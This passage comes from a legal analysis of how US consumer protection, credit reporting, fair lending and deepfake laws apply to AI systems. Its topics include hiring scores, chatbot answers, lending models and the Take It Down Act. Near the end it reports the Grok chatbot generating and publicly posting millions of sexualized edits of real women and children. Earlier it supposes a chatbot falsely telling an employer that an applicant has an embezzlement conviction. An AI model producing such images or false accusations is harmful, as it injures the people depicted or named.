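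TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that legislators should decide whether such old laws cover AI hiring. The act's age is a poor reason to dismiss the case, because its drafters were worried about computers and defined consumer reports by their use rather than by the technology. A better argument for dismissal is that some of the act's duties fit scores badly. An applicant can correct a wrong job title, but it is hard to say what "maximum possible accuracy" means for a predicted score of 2.5 out of 5.

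The act's procedures are also designed for employers that order reports on only a few finalists. An employer that receives 500 applications and runs a background check on one finalist may have to send that person a copy of the report before rejecting them. If it instead rejects 499 applicants because of their scores, it may have to send each of them a copy first. Software could do most of this work, but employers would probably face many more disputes.

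### When a company misreads the law

Even if Eightfold loses the argument over definitions, it may not owe statutory damages, because of *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007). The act requires an insurer to send an adverse action notice if it increases a customer's charge because of a credit report. Safeco charged new customers with weaker credit higher initial rates and sent them no notice, reasoning that an initial rate could not be an "increase" because the customer had not paid anything before.

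The Supreme Court rejected that reading, holding that a first price can be an increase if it is higher than what the customer would have been offered without the credit report. But the justices held that Safeco had not violated the act willfully. A willful violation includes a reckless one, but Safeco's mistake was not reckless because its reading had some basis in the text. No appeals court had ruled on the point, and the FTC had offered only an informal staff letter.

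A company accused of a willful violation therefore has more protection than Wyndham had under the Constitution's fair notice requirement. Wyndham lost because it could have foreseen an unfavorable ruling. Safeco avoided statutory damages even though the Supreme Court found that it had misread the law.

Eightfold could cite *Zabriskie* and the rescinded circular as evidence that its reading of the law is reasonable. If a judge agreed, applicants would have to prove negligence and their actual losses, which would mean showing that they would have been hired with a different score. Few could do that, and such claims would be hard to try as a class action. The first court to decide that hiring scores are consumer reports may therefore award little money, but companies sued later would find it harder to argue that the law was unclear.

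### Who can sue in federal court

Private plaintiffs face another obstacle, which the Supreme Court set out in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). In 2011, a dealership refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report flagged him as a possible match for a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people American businesses may not deal with. TransUnion had compared only first and last names with those on the list. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files.

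A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, for a total of about $60 million. The appeals court cut the punitive damages to $3,936.88 each and the total to about $40 million.

During the period covered by the case, TransUnion had sent businesses misleading reports about only 1,853 of these people. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that only they could recover damages for TransUnion's careless matching. Federal courts can hear a claim for damages only if the plaintiff suffered a concrete injury, and the majority compared the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter that its author left in a desk drawer. At the appeals court's per-person figure, the award for 1,853 people would come to about $9 million.

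Justice Thomas argued in dissent that TransUnion had violated a legal right Congress gave each of these people. His argument has force for people whose files were wrong and who could not know whether TransUnion would send those files to a lender the next month. The majority replied that a risk of future harm can justify an injunction, but not damages if the harm never occurs.

The Court had first moved in this direction in *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016). Thomas Robins complained that Spokeo's profile of him falsely said he was married, wealthy and held a graduate degree. The justices sent the case back to have his injury examined more closely, remarking that a wrong zip code alone would probably harm nobody. The Ninth Circuit then allowed him to continue because the errors in his profile could affect his job prospects.

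Applicants scored by Eightfold are in a better position than the 6,332, because employers received their scores. But an applicant who received a high score, or whose score nobody opened, may have no injury that a federal judge will recognize. If the judge found that the plaintiffs had no such injury, the case would return to the California court where it began. They might not do better there, because a California appeals court also required a concrete injury in a 2022 case under the act about hiring forms used by Circle K, a convenience store chain.

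The FTC does not need an injured plaintiff, so it can seek penalties from a consumer reporting agency with careless procedures even if the agency has not sent out a false report.

### A chatbot's false answer to an employer

Suppose an employer asks a general-purpose chatbot about Dana Reyes, who has applied for a bookkeeping job. The chatbot answers that she was convicted of embezzlement in 2019. This is false, but the employer believes it and hires someone else.

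The answer is a written "communication of any information". It counts even though it is false, because the act's accuracy duty would be pointless if the act did not cover false statements. A conviction for embezzlement bears on her "character" and "general reputation". The employer "used" the answer as a factor in deciding whether to hire her, which also meets this part of the definition on a literal reading.

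But a consumer report must come from a consumer reporting agency, and the claim is weaker on this point. The developer charges "monetary fees" if the employer has a paid subscription. If the employer used a free version, the developer can argue that it did not act for a fee, even though it charges other customers.

It is less certain whether the developer regularly engages in "assembling or evaluating" information on consumers. It collected enormous amounts of text to train the model, some of it about identifiable people, but it can argue that it was assembling language and not files on individuals. That argument is weaker if the chatbot searched the web for Reyes's name and combined the results, which is close to what Spokeo did. The developer would then cite *Zabriskie* and argue that the employer did the assembling with the developer's tool.

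The claim most likely fails because the developer does not act "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties". It built the chatbot to answer questions of every kind, and may have forbidden customers from using it for consumer reports. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have barred customers from using its models' output about a person to make decisions on credit, employment or housing.

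The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a similar claim in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters Corp.* (2019). A Georgia state agency had turned down a job applicant after Thomson Reuters's CLEAR database wrongly showed a theft conviction. The company made its customers promise not to use CLEAR for hiring, and it acted against some who broke the promise. The court held that a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it specifically intends to supply consumer reports, so one customer's misuse did not make Thomson Reuters one.

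A developer could lose this protection if it advertised the chatbot for researching job candidates or sold a version to recruiters, because it would then look like Spokeo. It might also lose the protection if it knew that many employers were screening applicants with the chatbot and did nothing, although *Kidd* leaves some doubt because that ruling depends on intent. A company that builds a hiring service on someone else's general-purpose model has a much weaker defense than the model's developer, because the service is meant to help employers choose whom to hire.

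If the chatbot's answer is not a consumer report, the employer does not have to show it to Reyes before rejecting her, so she may never learn why she was rejected. The developer also does not have to investigate her complaint within 30 days.

Reyes could sue for defamation if she found out. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false answer that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer. Reyes would have a stronger case because the employer believed the answer about her and she lost a job, but she would probably still have to show that the developer was at fault.

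Her situation fits a pattern that *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) found in 559 federal court opinions involving AI. The paper concludes that outcomes depend less on where AI has caused harm than on which harms existing statutes recognize. Its sample leaves out state courts and cases that ended before a judge wrote an opinion, so it cannot show how many people with Reyes's problem got some remedy.

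### The withdrawn data broker rule

In December 2024 the CFPB proposed a rule that would have made the purpose defense much harder to use. The rule targeted data brokers, which collect and sell personal information and often insist that they are not consumer reporting agencies. Under the proposal, information would have counted as "used" for an eligibility decision if the buyer used it that way, whatever the seller knew or intended. Brokers that sold information about a person's income, credit history or debts would generally have fallen under the act regardless of what the buyer did with it.

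The rule could have affected chatbots, though it was not written for them. An employer's use of a false answer would have counted against the developer, and the developer could no longer have relied on its terms of use alone. It could still have argued that it did not regularly assemble information on consumers.

The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying it was not "necessary or appropriate at this time". Plaintiffs can still ask judges to read the act the same way, and under *Loper Bright* judges would have had to decide the best reading themselves even if the rule had been adopted. But without the rule, companies can more easily argue that their own reading is reasonable under *Safeco*.

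### Specific reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a separate law that bans discrimination in lending, also requires a lender that rejects an application to give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally allows 30 days. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

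The CFPB applied this duty to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that a lender could not excuse a vague notice by saying that its model was too complex to understand. In 2023 it added that lenders could not just pick the closest reason on the government's sample form. For example, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of how she spent her money, "purchasing history" would probably be too general, and the lender would need to say which spending had counted against her.

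Finding the main reasons for a complex model's decision is harder than the circulars suggest. Suppose a lender requires a score of 620 and an applicant gets 590. If the lender replaces her debts with those of a typical approved borrower, her score rises by 15 points. If it replaces her short credit history instead, the score rises by 20, so her history looks like the main reason. The lender could also start from the typical borrower, who scores 700, and substitute the applicant's figures one at a time. Her debts might then lower the score by 50 points and her history by 30, so her debts look like the main reason. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the effect of debt on the score depends on credit history.

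The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders use different methods to select the reasons they give applicants, such as a comparison with applicants who scored at or just above the minimum. A lender could therefore choose the method that produces the more convenient reason, as long as it actually relied on that reason. Regulators can check whether the lender relied on it only if they can examine the model.

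The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but lenders must still give specific reasons for denying credit because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require it. Those laws give job applicants no similar right. If Kistler and Bhaumik win, employers will have to show rejected applicants their reports but will not have to explain why they chose someone else.

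## Lending algorithms: does "unfair" include discrimination?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal and bans discrimination in any part of a credit transaction. A lender may not treat applicants worse because of their race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because their income comes from public assistance. The ban covers only credit, which leaves a gap in fair lending law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Texas federal district court invalidates CFPB exam manual changes* (2023) gives the example of a bank refusing someone a checking account, which the ban may not cover.

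Other federal discrimination laws have similar limits. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing and home loans. Both apply mainly to decision-makers such as employers, landlords and lenders. A company that sells scoring software to a bank can be hard to sue, even if its software is the reason the bank turned people down. An older civil rights law bans racial discrimination in almost any private contract, but only if the discrimination is intentional.

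Intent is a poor test for discrimination by AI, because a model can learn from past data to favor one group even if nobody intended it. Plaintiffs therefore rely on disparate impact, which is discrimination shown by unequal results. They first show that a neutral-looking policy produces worse results for a protected group. The lender must then show a legitimate business reason for the policy. If the lender does, the plaintiffs can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose.

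### The argument for using Section 5

Selbst and Barocas (2023), in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the FTC could fill these gaps by treating discriminatory AI as an unfair practice. Section 5 covers most kinds of business, so the FTC could act in markets that no discrimination law mentions. It could sue the software vendor as well as the bank. It could also challenge harms that don't involve a decision about a person, such as when a consumer product works badly for people with dark skin. They propose that the FTC build up specific duties case by case, as it did in data security.

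The proposal has the weaknesses of the data security settlements, and FTC commissioners also disagree about whether an unintended gap between racial groups is a wrong that their agency may correct. In the Wyndham case, by contrast, nobody disputed that stolen card numbers were bad for customers.

That disagreement became public in October 2022, when the FTC settled with Passport Automotive Group, a chain of car dealerships accused of charging Black and Latino customers higher financing costs and fees. Passport paid $3.3 million. The FTC used both the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and, for the first time, an unfairness claim aimed at discrimination. Commissioner Noah Phillips objected that the FTC Act is not a discrimination law and contains nothing about disparate impact. Because the credit law already covered the loans, the case did not show whether Section 5 of the FTC Act could reach discrimination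 outside that law.

### A biased lending model under the unfairness test

Suppose a lender's model approves 60 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants, so the Black approval rate is 0.83 of the white rate. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025), where UDAP stands for unfair and deceptive acts or practices, cites a suggestion that a ratio below 0.90 is large enough to matter in a disparate impact case. The lender would then have to justify its model.

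An unfairness case needs more evidence at the start, because the FTC must show an injury and not just a gap between groups. An applicant who would have repaid the loan, and who has to borrow elsewhere at a cost of $1,000 more, is clearly injured. An applicant who would have defaulted may be better off without the loan. The FTC therefore has to estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid, but the lender has no repayment records for people it turned down. Economists could study similar people who borrowed from other lenders, but the lender's experts would dispute the comparison.

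The second element, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, is easier to show. Applicants cannot change their race, and they cannot tell from a rejection letter that a model is biased. They could apply to another lender, but that lender may use similar software.

The third element depends on what counts as a benefit. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 200 Black applicants a year, for a total injury of $200,000. A different model would wrongly reject only 100 but cost the lender $60,000 more in defaults. Choosing the first model over the second causes $100,000 of injury and saves $60,000, so the choice is unfair. But if the lender may count everything its model does for customers, such as saving them $2 million a year in interest compared with using loan officers, the benefits outweigh the whole $200,000.

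Gillis and colleagues avoid the second result by counting only the model's predictive accuracy as a benefit, leaving out broader claims about lower prices and wider access to loans. That is hard to reconcile with 45(n), which refers to benefits "to consumers or to competition", because lower prices are the clearest example of such a benefit. The comparison used for the invented app and its age check reaches the same result without excluding lower prices. It counts only the benefits that customers would lose if the lender switched models, and here they would keep nearly all of the $2 million.

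The unfairness test also does not depend on who bears the injury. Suppose the second model wrongly rejected 100 fewer Black applicants and 100 more white applicants, with the same harm to each. Total consumer injury would be the same under both models, so the FTC could not use it to show that the first model is unfair. A disparate impact plaintiff would have a much better claim, because the second model narrows the gap between the groups. The FTC could cite the public policy against discrimination as evidence, but 45(n) does not let it base the case mainly on that policy. Gillis and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the gap as the injury, but that assumes an answer to the question that has divided the commissioners.

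### Comparing the two tests on simulated lenders

*Algorithmic UDAP* is the first attempt to turn the unfairness test into criteria that a programmer could apply to a model. Gillis and colleagues used three public datasets: income data from the 1994 US census, credit records from Germany, and mortgage applications in the Boston area. For each dataset they trained between 250 and 464 models and measured each model's accuracy, meaning the share of its predictions that were correct, and the gap between groups in the rate of favorable predictions. They compared groups by race in the American data and by sex in the German data.

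Gillis and colleagues then chose a baseline model to represent a lender's current system and asked which of the other models each legal test would accept as a replacement. For disparate impact, they let a replacement lose only a fixed amount of accuracy, at most two points. Lenders often use a limit of that kind, though some accept any replacement that outperforms their previous system. For unfairness, a replacement had to narrow the gap by a set number of points for each point of accuracy it lost, ranging from one in the loosest version of the test to four in the strictest.

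The two tests accepted different models. In the census data, one model lost less than a point of accuracy and narrowed the gap by 0.75 points. It passed the looser disparate impact limits but failed every version of the unfairness test, because it narrowed the gap too little for the accuracy it lost. In the German data, some models nearly closed the gap but were 4.5 percent less accurate. They failed the fixed limit but would pass at an exchange rate of one for one. In the Boston data, one model was both more accurate and more equal than the baseline, so it passed both tests.

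For the Boston data, Gillis and colleagues deliberately chose a baseline model that was worse than other available models. They argue that this is realistic because a lender that searches only for accuracy seldom finds the models that are nearly as accurate and much fairer. If they are right, the cheapest precaution against a biased model is to look for another one, and a regulator could require that search without deciding how much accuracy to give up for more equality.

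The simulations don't show which test is stricter in real lending, because the results depend on limits and exchange rates that the researchers chose and no agency has endorsed. Accuracy is also only a rough measure of a lender's financial results, because it counts a default and the rejection of a good customer as equal mistakes, when the lender typically loses far more on the default. Gillis and colleagues present their numbers as one reasonable interpretation and ask regulators to settle the open questions.

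### The CFPB tells its examiners to look for discrimination

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the CFPB power over "unfair, deceptive, or abusive" practices in consumer finance, with an unfairness test copied from the FTC's. The CFPB sends examiners into banks and other financial companies, where they can read internal documents and question staff. In March 2022 it tried to settle whether unfair practices include discrimination by revising the examiners' manual to say that they do, even when fair lending law doesn't cover it.

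Under the new instructions, examiners were to check whether a company tested all its decision-making for discrimination, both before and after adopting a policy. They could ask for algorithms and customers' demographic data. They were also to check that outside vendors did not cause "disproportionately adverse impacts on a discriminatory basis". In effect, a bank had to test the model it used to open checking accounts much as it tested the one it used for loans.

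The US Chamber of Commerce and several other trade associations sued the CFPB in the federal district court for the Eastern District of Texas. Judge J. Campbell Barker ruled for them in *Chamber of Commerce v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* on September 8, 2023. The CFPB had argued that the manual was not a final decision that anyone could challenge. Barker disagreed, because the manual committed the agency's staff to a legal position about what "unfair" meant.

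### How the major questions doctrine decided the case

Barker first asked whether the power the CFPB claimed was important enough to trigger the major questions doctrine. If it was, a plausible reading of the statute would not be enough.

He found that it was, for several reasons. Companies were spending millions of dollars a year to comply with the manual. States decide in their own discrimination laws which groups to protect and which defenses to allow, and the CFPB could have overridden those decisions. Congress normally makes these decisions itself when it passes a discrimination law, often after hard bargaining. It also rarely authorizes disparate impact claims, which can raise constitutional problems if they push companies toward racial quotas.

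Barker then looked for clear permission from Congress and found none. In Dodd-Frank, Congress told the CFPB to protect consumers from unfair, deceptive or abusive practices "and from discrimination". He took this wording to mean that discrimination was separate from unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Congress had also given the agency an explicit role in enforcing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which lists protected groups and exceptions. The definition of unfairness contains no such list and does not mention discrimination.

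The CFPB's best argument was that the definition doesn't mention data security or termite contracts either. Any practice that meets the three elements is unfair, and discrimination can meet them. Barker conceded that this had "a certain appeal". The CFPB added that Congress had borrowed the definition from the FTC Act, which regulators had read broadly. Barker replied, citing Beales's history, that the FTC's own view had changed over the decades and that the agency had at times described unfairness as protecting consumers' free choice. He also quoted Selbst and Barocas, who acknowledged that their reading "may not be obvious" because people usually think of discrimination as a separate problem. If even its supporters thought the reading might not be obvious, it could not be the clear permission he required.

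Some of this reasoning is weak. Compliance costs of millions of dollars a year are small for the financial industry, and the Supreme Court put the economic impact of the eviction ban it blocked in 2021 at nearly $50 billion. The word "and" does not prove that two categories never overlap, since Congress also lists "unfair" and "deceptive" separately and most deceptive practices would be unfair too. Barker's point about the missing list of protected groups is stronger. The CFPB was claiming the power to decide for itself who was protected, in every financial product, with no defenses written into the law. A narrower claim might have done better, such as that a bank acts unfairly if it refuses accounts to people because of their race.

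The Third Circuit had rejected Wyndham's related argument because the narrower privacy laws did not conflict with Section 5. Barker did not look for a conflict. He applied the major questions doctrine, under which the CFPB lost because the statute was unclear.

### After the ruling

Barker canceled the changes to the manual and barred the CFPB from applying them to members of the associations that had sued. He also ruled that the agency's funding was unconstitutional, because he was bound by a decision of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above him. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in May 2024, which left his reading of "unfair" as the only support for his judgment. The CFPB appealed but dropped the appeal under the Trump administration, and the Fifth Circuit dismissed it on May 1, 2025. No appeals court has decided whether discrimination can be unfair.

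The ruling does not bind the FTC, but Kelley Drye's *Texas Court Puts Hold on CFPB's Use of Unfairness Authority* warned that it could affect that agency's discrimination cases. An FTC lawyer could point out that the FTC Act, unlike Dodd-Frank, does not set discrimination apart from unfairness. A defendant could answer that the question is more "major" for the FTC because it covers most of the economy rather than one industry. Three months after the ruling, the FTC charged Rite Aid with carelessness, not discrimination.

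*Loper Bright* ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of statutes, which makes a second attempt to treat discrimination as unfair harder. It would not have changed Barker's decision, because the CFPB never asked him to defer to its reading. But a future CFPB or FTC that wrote a formal rule calling discrimination unfair could not ask for deference. It could still argue that Congress left some judgment to the agency, since both agencies have express power to write rules naming particular unfair practices. Judges would decide how far that power extends, and a company challenging the rule would raise the major questions doctrine.

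### Massachusetts and the student lender Earnest

State attorneys general can also use their own states' laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that uses algorithmic models to decide who gets a loan and on what terms. According to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*, the allegations rested on the Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act and the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

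One of Earnest's models used the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate at which borrowers from a particular school default on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and credit history could therefore get different answers because they had attended different schools. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) alleges that this made the model more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones for one loan product. Earnest also had a "Knockout Rule" that automatically rejected applicants because of their immigration status.

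The attorney general alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. A model trained that way learns to copy the loan officers, including any prejudices they had. Earnest also sent rejected applicants inaccurate explanations, which would violate the duty to give specific reasons, whatever the cause of the rejection.

Earnest agreed to stop using the school default rate and the Knockout Rule, to write detailed policies on its use of AI, and to report regularly to the attorney general. A judge could check whether Earnest complied with these terms. But no court ruled on the allegations, and the announcement included no weighing of costs and benefits, so the settlement gives lenders little guidance on how much accuracy they must give up.

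Massachusetts law gave the attorney general a broader basis for claiming unfairness than the FTC has. The state's courts take guidance from federal decisions on Section 5, but they have kept a test much like the FTC's old cigarette factors, in which a violation of established public policy can help make a practice unfair. Because Massachusetts has laws against discrimination, the attorney general could argue that a discriminatory model violates public policy without proving that its harms outweigh its benefits. She had also warned companies in April 2024 that the state's consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws applied to AI.

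Not every state could have brought this case. All fifty have consumer protection acts, but Gillis and colleagues report that seven exclude most lenders and twenty-one exempt insurance companies. Some states are instead writing specific duties for companies that use AI in important decisions, as Colorado did in 2024.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

A lawyer who doubted that "unfair" included discrimination could once point to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as settled law, but that law has also become less certain. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB proposed a matching change to Regulation B that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The agency adopted the change without revision on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21.

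Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" to apply to credit decisions. The new text in CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the act does not provide for such a test. Under the official commentary in CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, a neutral factor is illegal only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favor or harm a group.

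The difference between the two versions may be modest for a human loan officer, because a pattern of rejections can be evidence of intent, but it is large for a model. A lender that picks postal codes to exclude Black neighborhoods still breaks the law, while one whose model produces the same pattern by searching thousands of variables for the best prediction probably does not. Even if the lender discovers the pattern, it may not be liable, since the Supreme Court has held in constitutional cases that knowing about an unequal effect is different from intending it.

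The CFPB based the change on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and the other listed characteristics. The act does not include a phrase like the one in Title VII that bans employment practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers because of race. The Supreme Court relied on wording similar to Title VII's in the Fair Housing Act when it allowed disparate impact claims over housing in 2015. The CFPB also worried that lenders would take race into account to avoid unequal results, and that uncertainty would discourage them from trying new methods.

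Opponents of the rule replied that a 1976 Senate report said courts were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and that the Ninth Circuit had accepted such claims. They also noted that the act makes intent one factor in setting punitive damages, which implies that some violations are unintentional. This last point is weaker than it seems, because a lender can break the act by accident just by forgetting to send a notice. The Senate report is stronger evidence of what Congress wanted, but the current Supreme Court gives far more weight to a statute's text than to committee reports.

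The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued over the rule in Washington in May 2026. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule stays in force while the two sides file written arguments, which are due to end on January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The same blog predicts that the case will eventually reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. *Loper Bright* also applies when an agency reads a discrimination law narrowly, so the judges in both cases do not have to defer to the CFPB's new reading.

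Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. For other lenders, a victory for the plaintiffs would have little effect on past loans, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects a lender that follows an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. A student lender that used a school's default rate today could probably rely on that protection against a disparate impact claim under the federal act, but it would have no such protection under the Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act.

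## Sexual deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

Congress wrote a new law for sexual deepfakes, whereas regulators of lending algorithms have had to rely on laws from the 1970s or earlier. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI, and "nudify" tools can turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, made it a crime to publish such images without consent and required online platforms to remove them on request. The Act doesn't forbid making the images or offering a tool that makes them. That omission became important in January 2026, when users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok flooded the social network X with sexualized pictures of women and children.

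### Publishing an intimate image

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic image. Under the act, agreeing to have a picture taken does not count as agreeing to its publication.

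If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that she had not voluntarily exposed, in a public or commercial setting, what the image shows, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that publishing it was meant to cause harm or did cause harm. Harm includes psychological and reputational harm, whereas the FTC's unfairness test ordinarily excludes emotional harm. If the victim is a child, prosecutors must show that the publisher wanted to humiliate, harass or abuse the child, or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of children. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime.

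The Act uses the definition of "intimate" from a 2022 law, which covers only images that show nudity, sexual conduct or bodily sexual fluids. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini therefore falls outside the Act, even if she finds it humiliating.

### Removal within 48 hours

The Act's second part requires covered platforms to let people request the removal of intimate images of themselves. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A cropped copy is not identical, so the victim may have to report it separately.

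Covered platforms are mainly public websites and apps that provide a forum for users' posts, but they also include sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. The definition excludes email, broadband providers and most sites that choose their own content.

The FTC enforces this duty with its existing powers. If a platform fails to "reasonably comply", the law treats the failure as a violation of an FTC trade regulation rule, so the agency can seek up to $53,088 per violation for a first offense. The Act also lets the FTC enforce the duty against nonprofits, most of which Section 5 does not cover. It does not let victims sue a platform that ignores them.

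### The FTC's first months of enforcement

Platforms had a year to prepare before the FTC began enforcing the takedown duty on May 19, 2026. Earlier that month, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. The agency also opened a website for complaints on May 19. The FTC (2026) advised platforms to make removal requests easy to track, for example by giving each one a number.

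The FTC then warned 12 companies offering nudify tools. The only specific violation the FTC (2026) named in its letter was the lack of a process for requesting removal of images that appeared on the site. The companies could fix that by adding a form and keep selling their tools. A company that sends each fake privately to the customer who ordered it might have nothing to remove, because the Act's removal duty applies only to images published on the platform.

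In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026), and it scheduled a December event to explain the Act to librarians. It appears not to have announced a case against any platform by early December. FTC investigations are usually confidential and often take more than a year, so the lack of an announced case is weak evidence of how well platforms are complying.

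### The flood of images from Grok

xAI built Grok and has since become part of SpaceX and taken the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. In December 2025, Grok gave all X users tools to generate and edit images. People began replying to photographs of women and children with requests that Grok undress them, and Grok posted the results publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, over nine days according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It classed 12,995 of them (65 percent) as sexualized, which implies about 3 million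 in total. It also estimated that 23,000 images showed children, but this figure is less certain because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample.

Neither estimate shows how many of these images the Take It Down Act would cover. Many of the requests were for bikinis or sexual poses rather than nudity, and some of the images may have shown invented people.

The Act was also only partly in force. Publishing intimate forgeries was already a crime, but the duty to remove them would not take effect for another four months. Even if that duty had applied, victims would have had to find and report each image. At the nonprofit's estimated rate of 190 sexualized images a minute, Grok would have made about 547,000 more during the 48 hours the Act gives X to answer a single request.

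The removal duty now covers X, but it may not cover Grok's separate app and website, which mainly answer users in private. X restricted the feature on January 14, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the app still undressed real people.

### How governments responded

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and other countries opened or widened investigations. xAI responded by limiting image generation on X to paying users. Virginia's attorney general later complained that this "simply made that generation profitable".

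California's attorney general opened an investigation and, on January 16, ordered xAI to stop. A week later, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general wrote to the company, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL DEMANDS ACTION FROM XAI* (2026). They asked how xAI would make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove the existing ones and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their posts, according to the D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

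Police arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, some after X had reported them. Victims sued xAI, and in July xAI sued one of its own users. The company has argued that prosecution should fall on the people who misuse its tool. This argument has some merit because the users chose the victims, but they could not have produced millions of images in 11 days without a tool that accepted their requests.

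### Testing the tool against the unfairness test

The FTC could have used Section 5 to challenge xAI for offering an image editor without blocking edits that undressed real people. Rytr's defense that it did not know of misuse would not have helped xAI for long, because Grok's account posted the images on the company's own social network.

Injury would have been the hardest element to prove. Some victims probably lost work, paid for therapy or received threats, but most of the harm was distress and humiliation. The FTC has a useful precedent in its 2018 case against EMP Media, which ran a website of intimate images posted without consent. The FTC alleged that publishing the images with people's personal information was unfair. But that case ended without a contested ruling, and the Eleventh Circuit doubted in LabMD's case that purely emotional or reputational harm was enough.

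Victims could not reasonably have avoided the injury, because even if a woman had deleted every photo of herself from X, someone else could still have uploaded one.

Virginia alleges that most major AI developers had already built safeguards against sexualized images, which would be good evidence that xAI could afford them. Suppose a filter would have cost $150,000 to run and wrongly refused 100,000 harmless edits worth 50 cents each, for a total cost of $200,000. If one in 10,000 of the 3 million images led to a $1,000 financial loss, the injury would be $300,000 and the practice would be unfair. If only one in 50,000 did, the injury would be $60,000, and the FTC would lose unless the judge also counted distress. Valuing the distress of 100,000 victims at $10 each would add $1 million, and the FTC would win.

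A developer could object that a filter would also block art, satire and swimwear advertisements. The FTC would have to count those losses, but it could keep them small by asking the developer only to block requests to undress a recognizable person in an uploaded photo.

### Who sued

The FTC does not appear to have tried this theory against xAI. Engadget's *Baltimore sues xAI over Grok deepfakes* reported in March 2026 that the federal government had taken no action against the company. In May the FTC sent X the same reminder about the Take It Down Act that it sent 14 other companies.

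The FTC has acted against weak safeguards elsewhere. In September 2025 it settled with Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, which it had accused of "doing little to block" child sexual abuse material. Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025) argues that the settlement endangers criminal prosecutions. Companies now search for such material voluntarily, but if the government orders a search, a defendant can argue that the company was acting for the police and needed a warrant. An order against Grok's developer could avoid much of this problem by requiring Grok to refuse certain requests, rather than requiring the company to search users' files.

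State and city lawyers have relied on broad consumer laws. California's letter cited its unfair business practices law, among others, according to ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*. The City of Baltimore (2026) sued xAI, X and SpaceX in March, accusing them of unfair and deceptive practices under a city ordinance. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, as Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Virginia seeks $2,500 per willful violation and the companies' gains from the tool.

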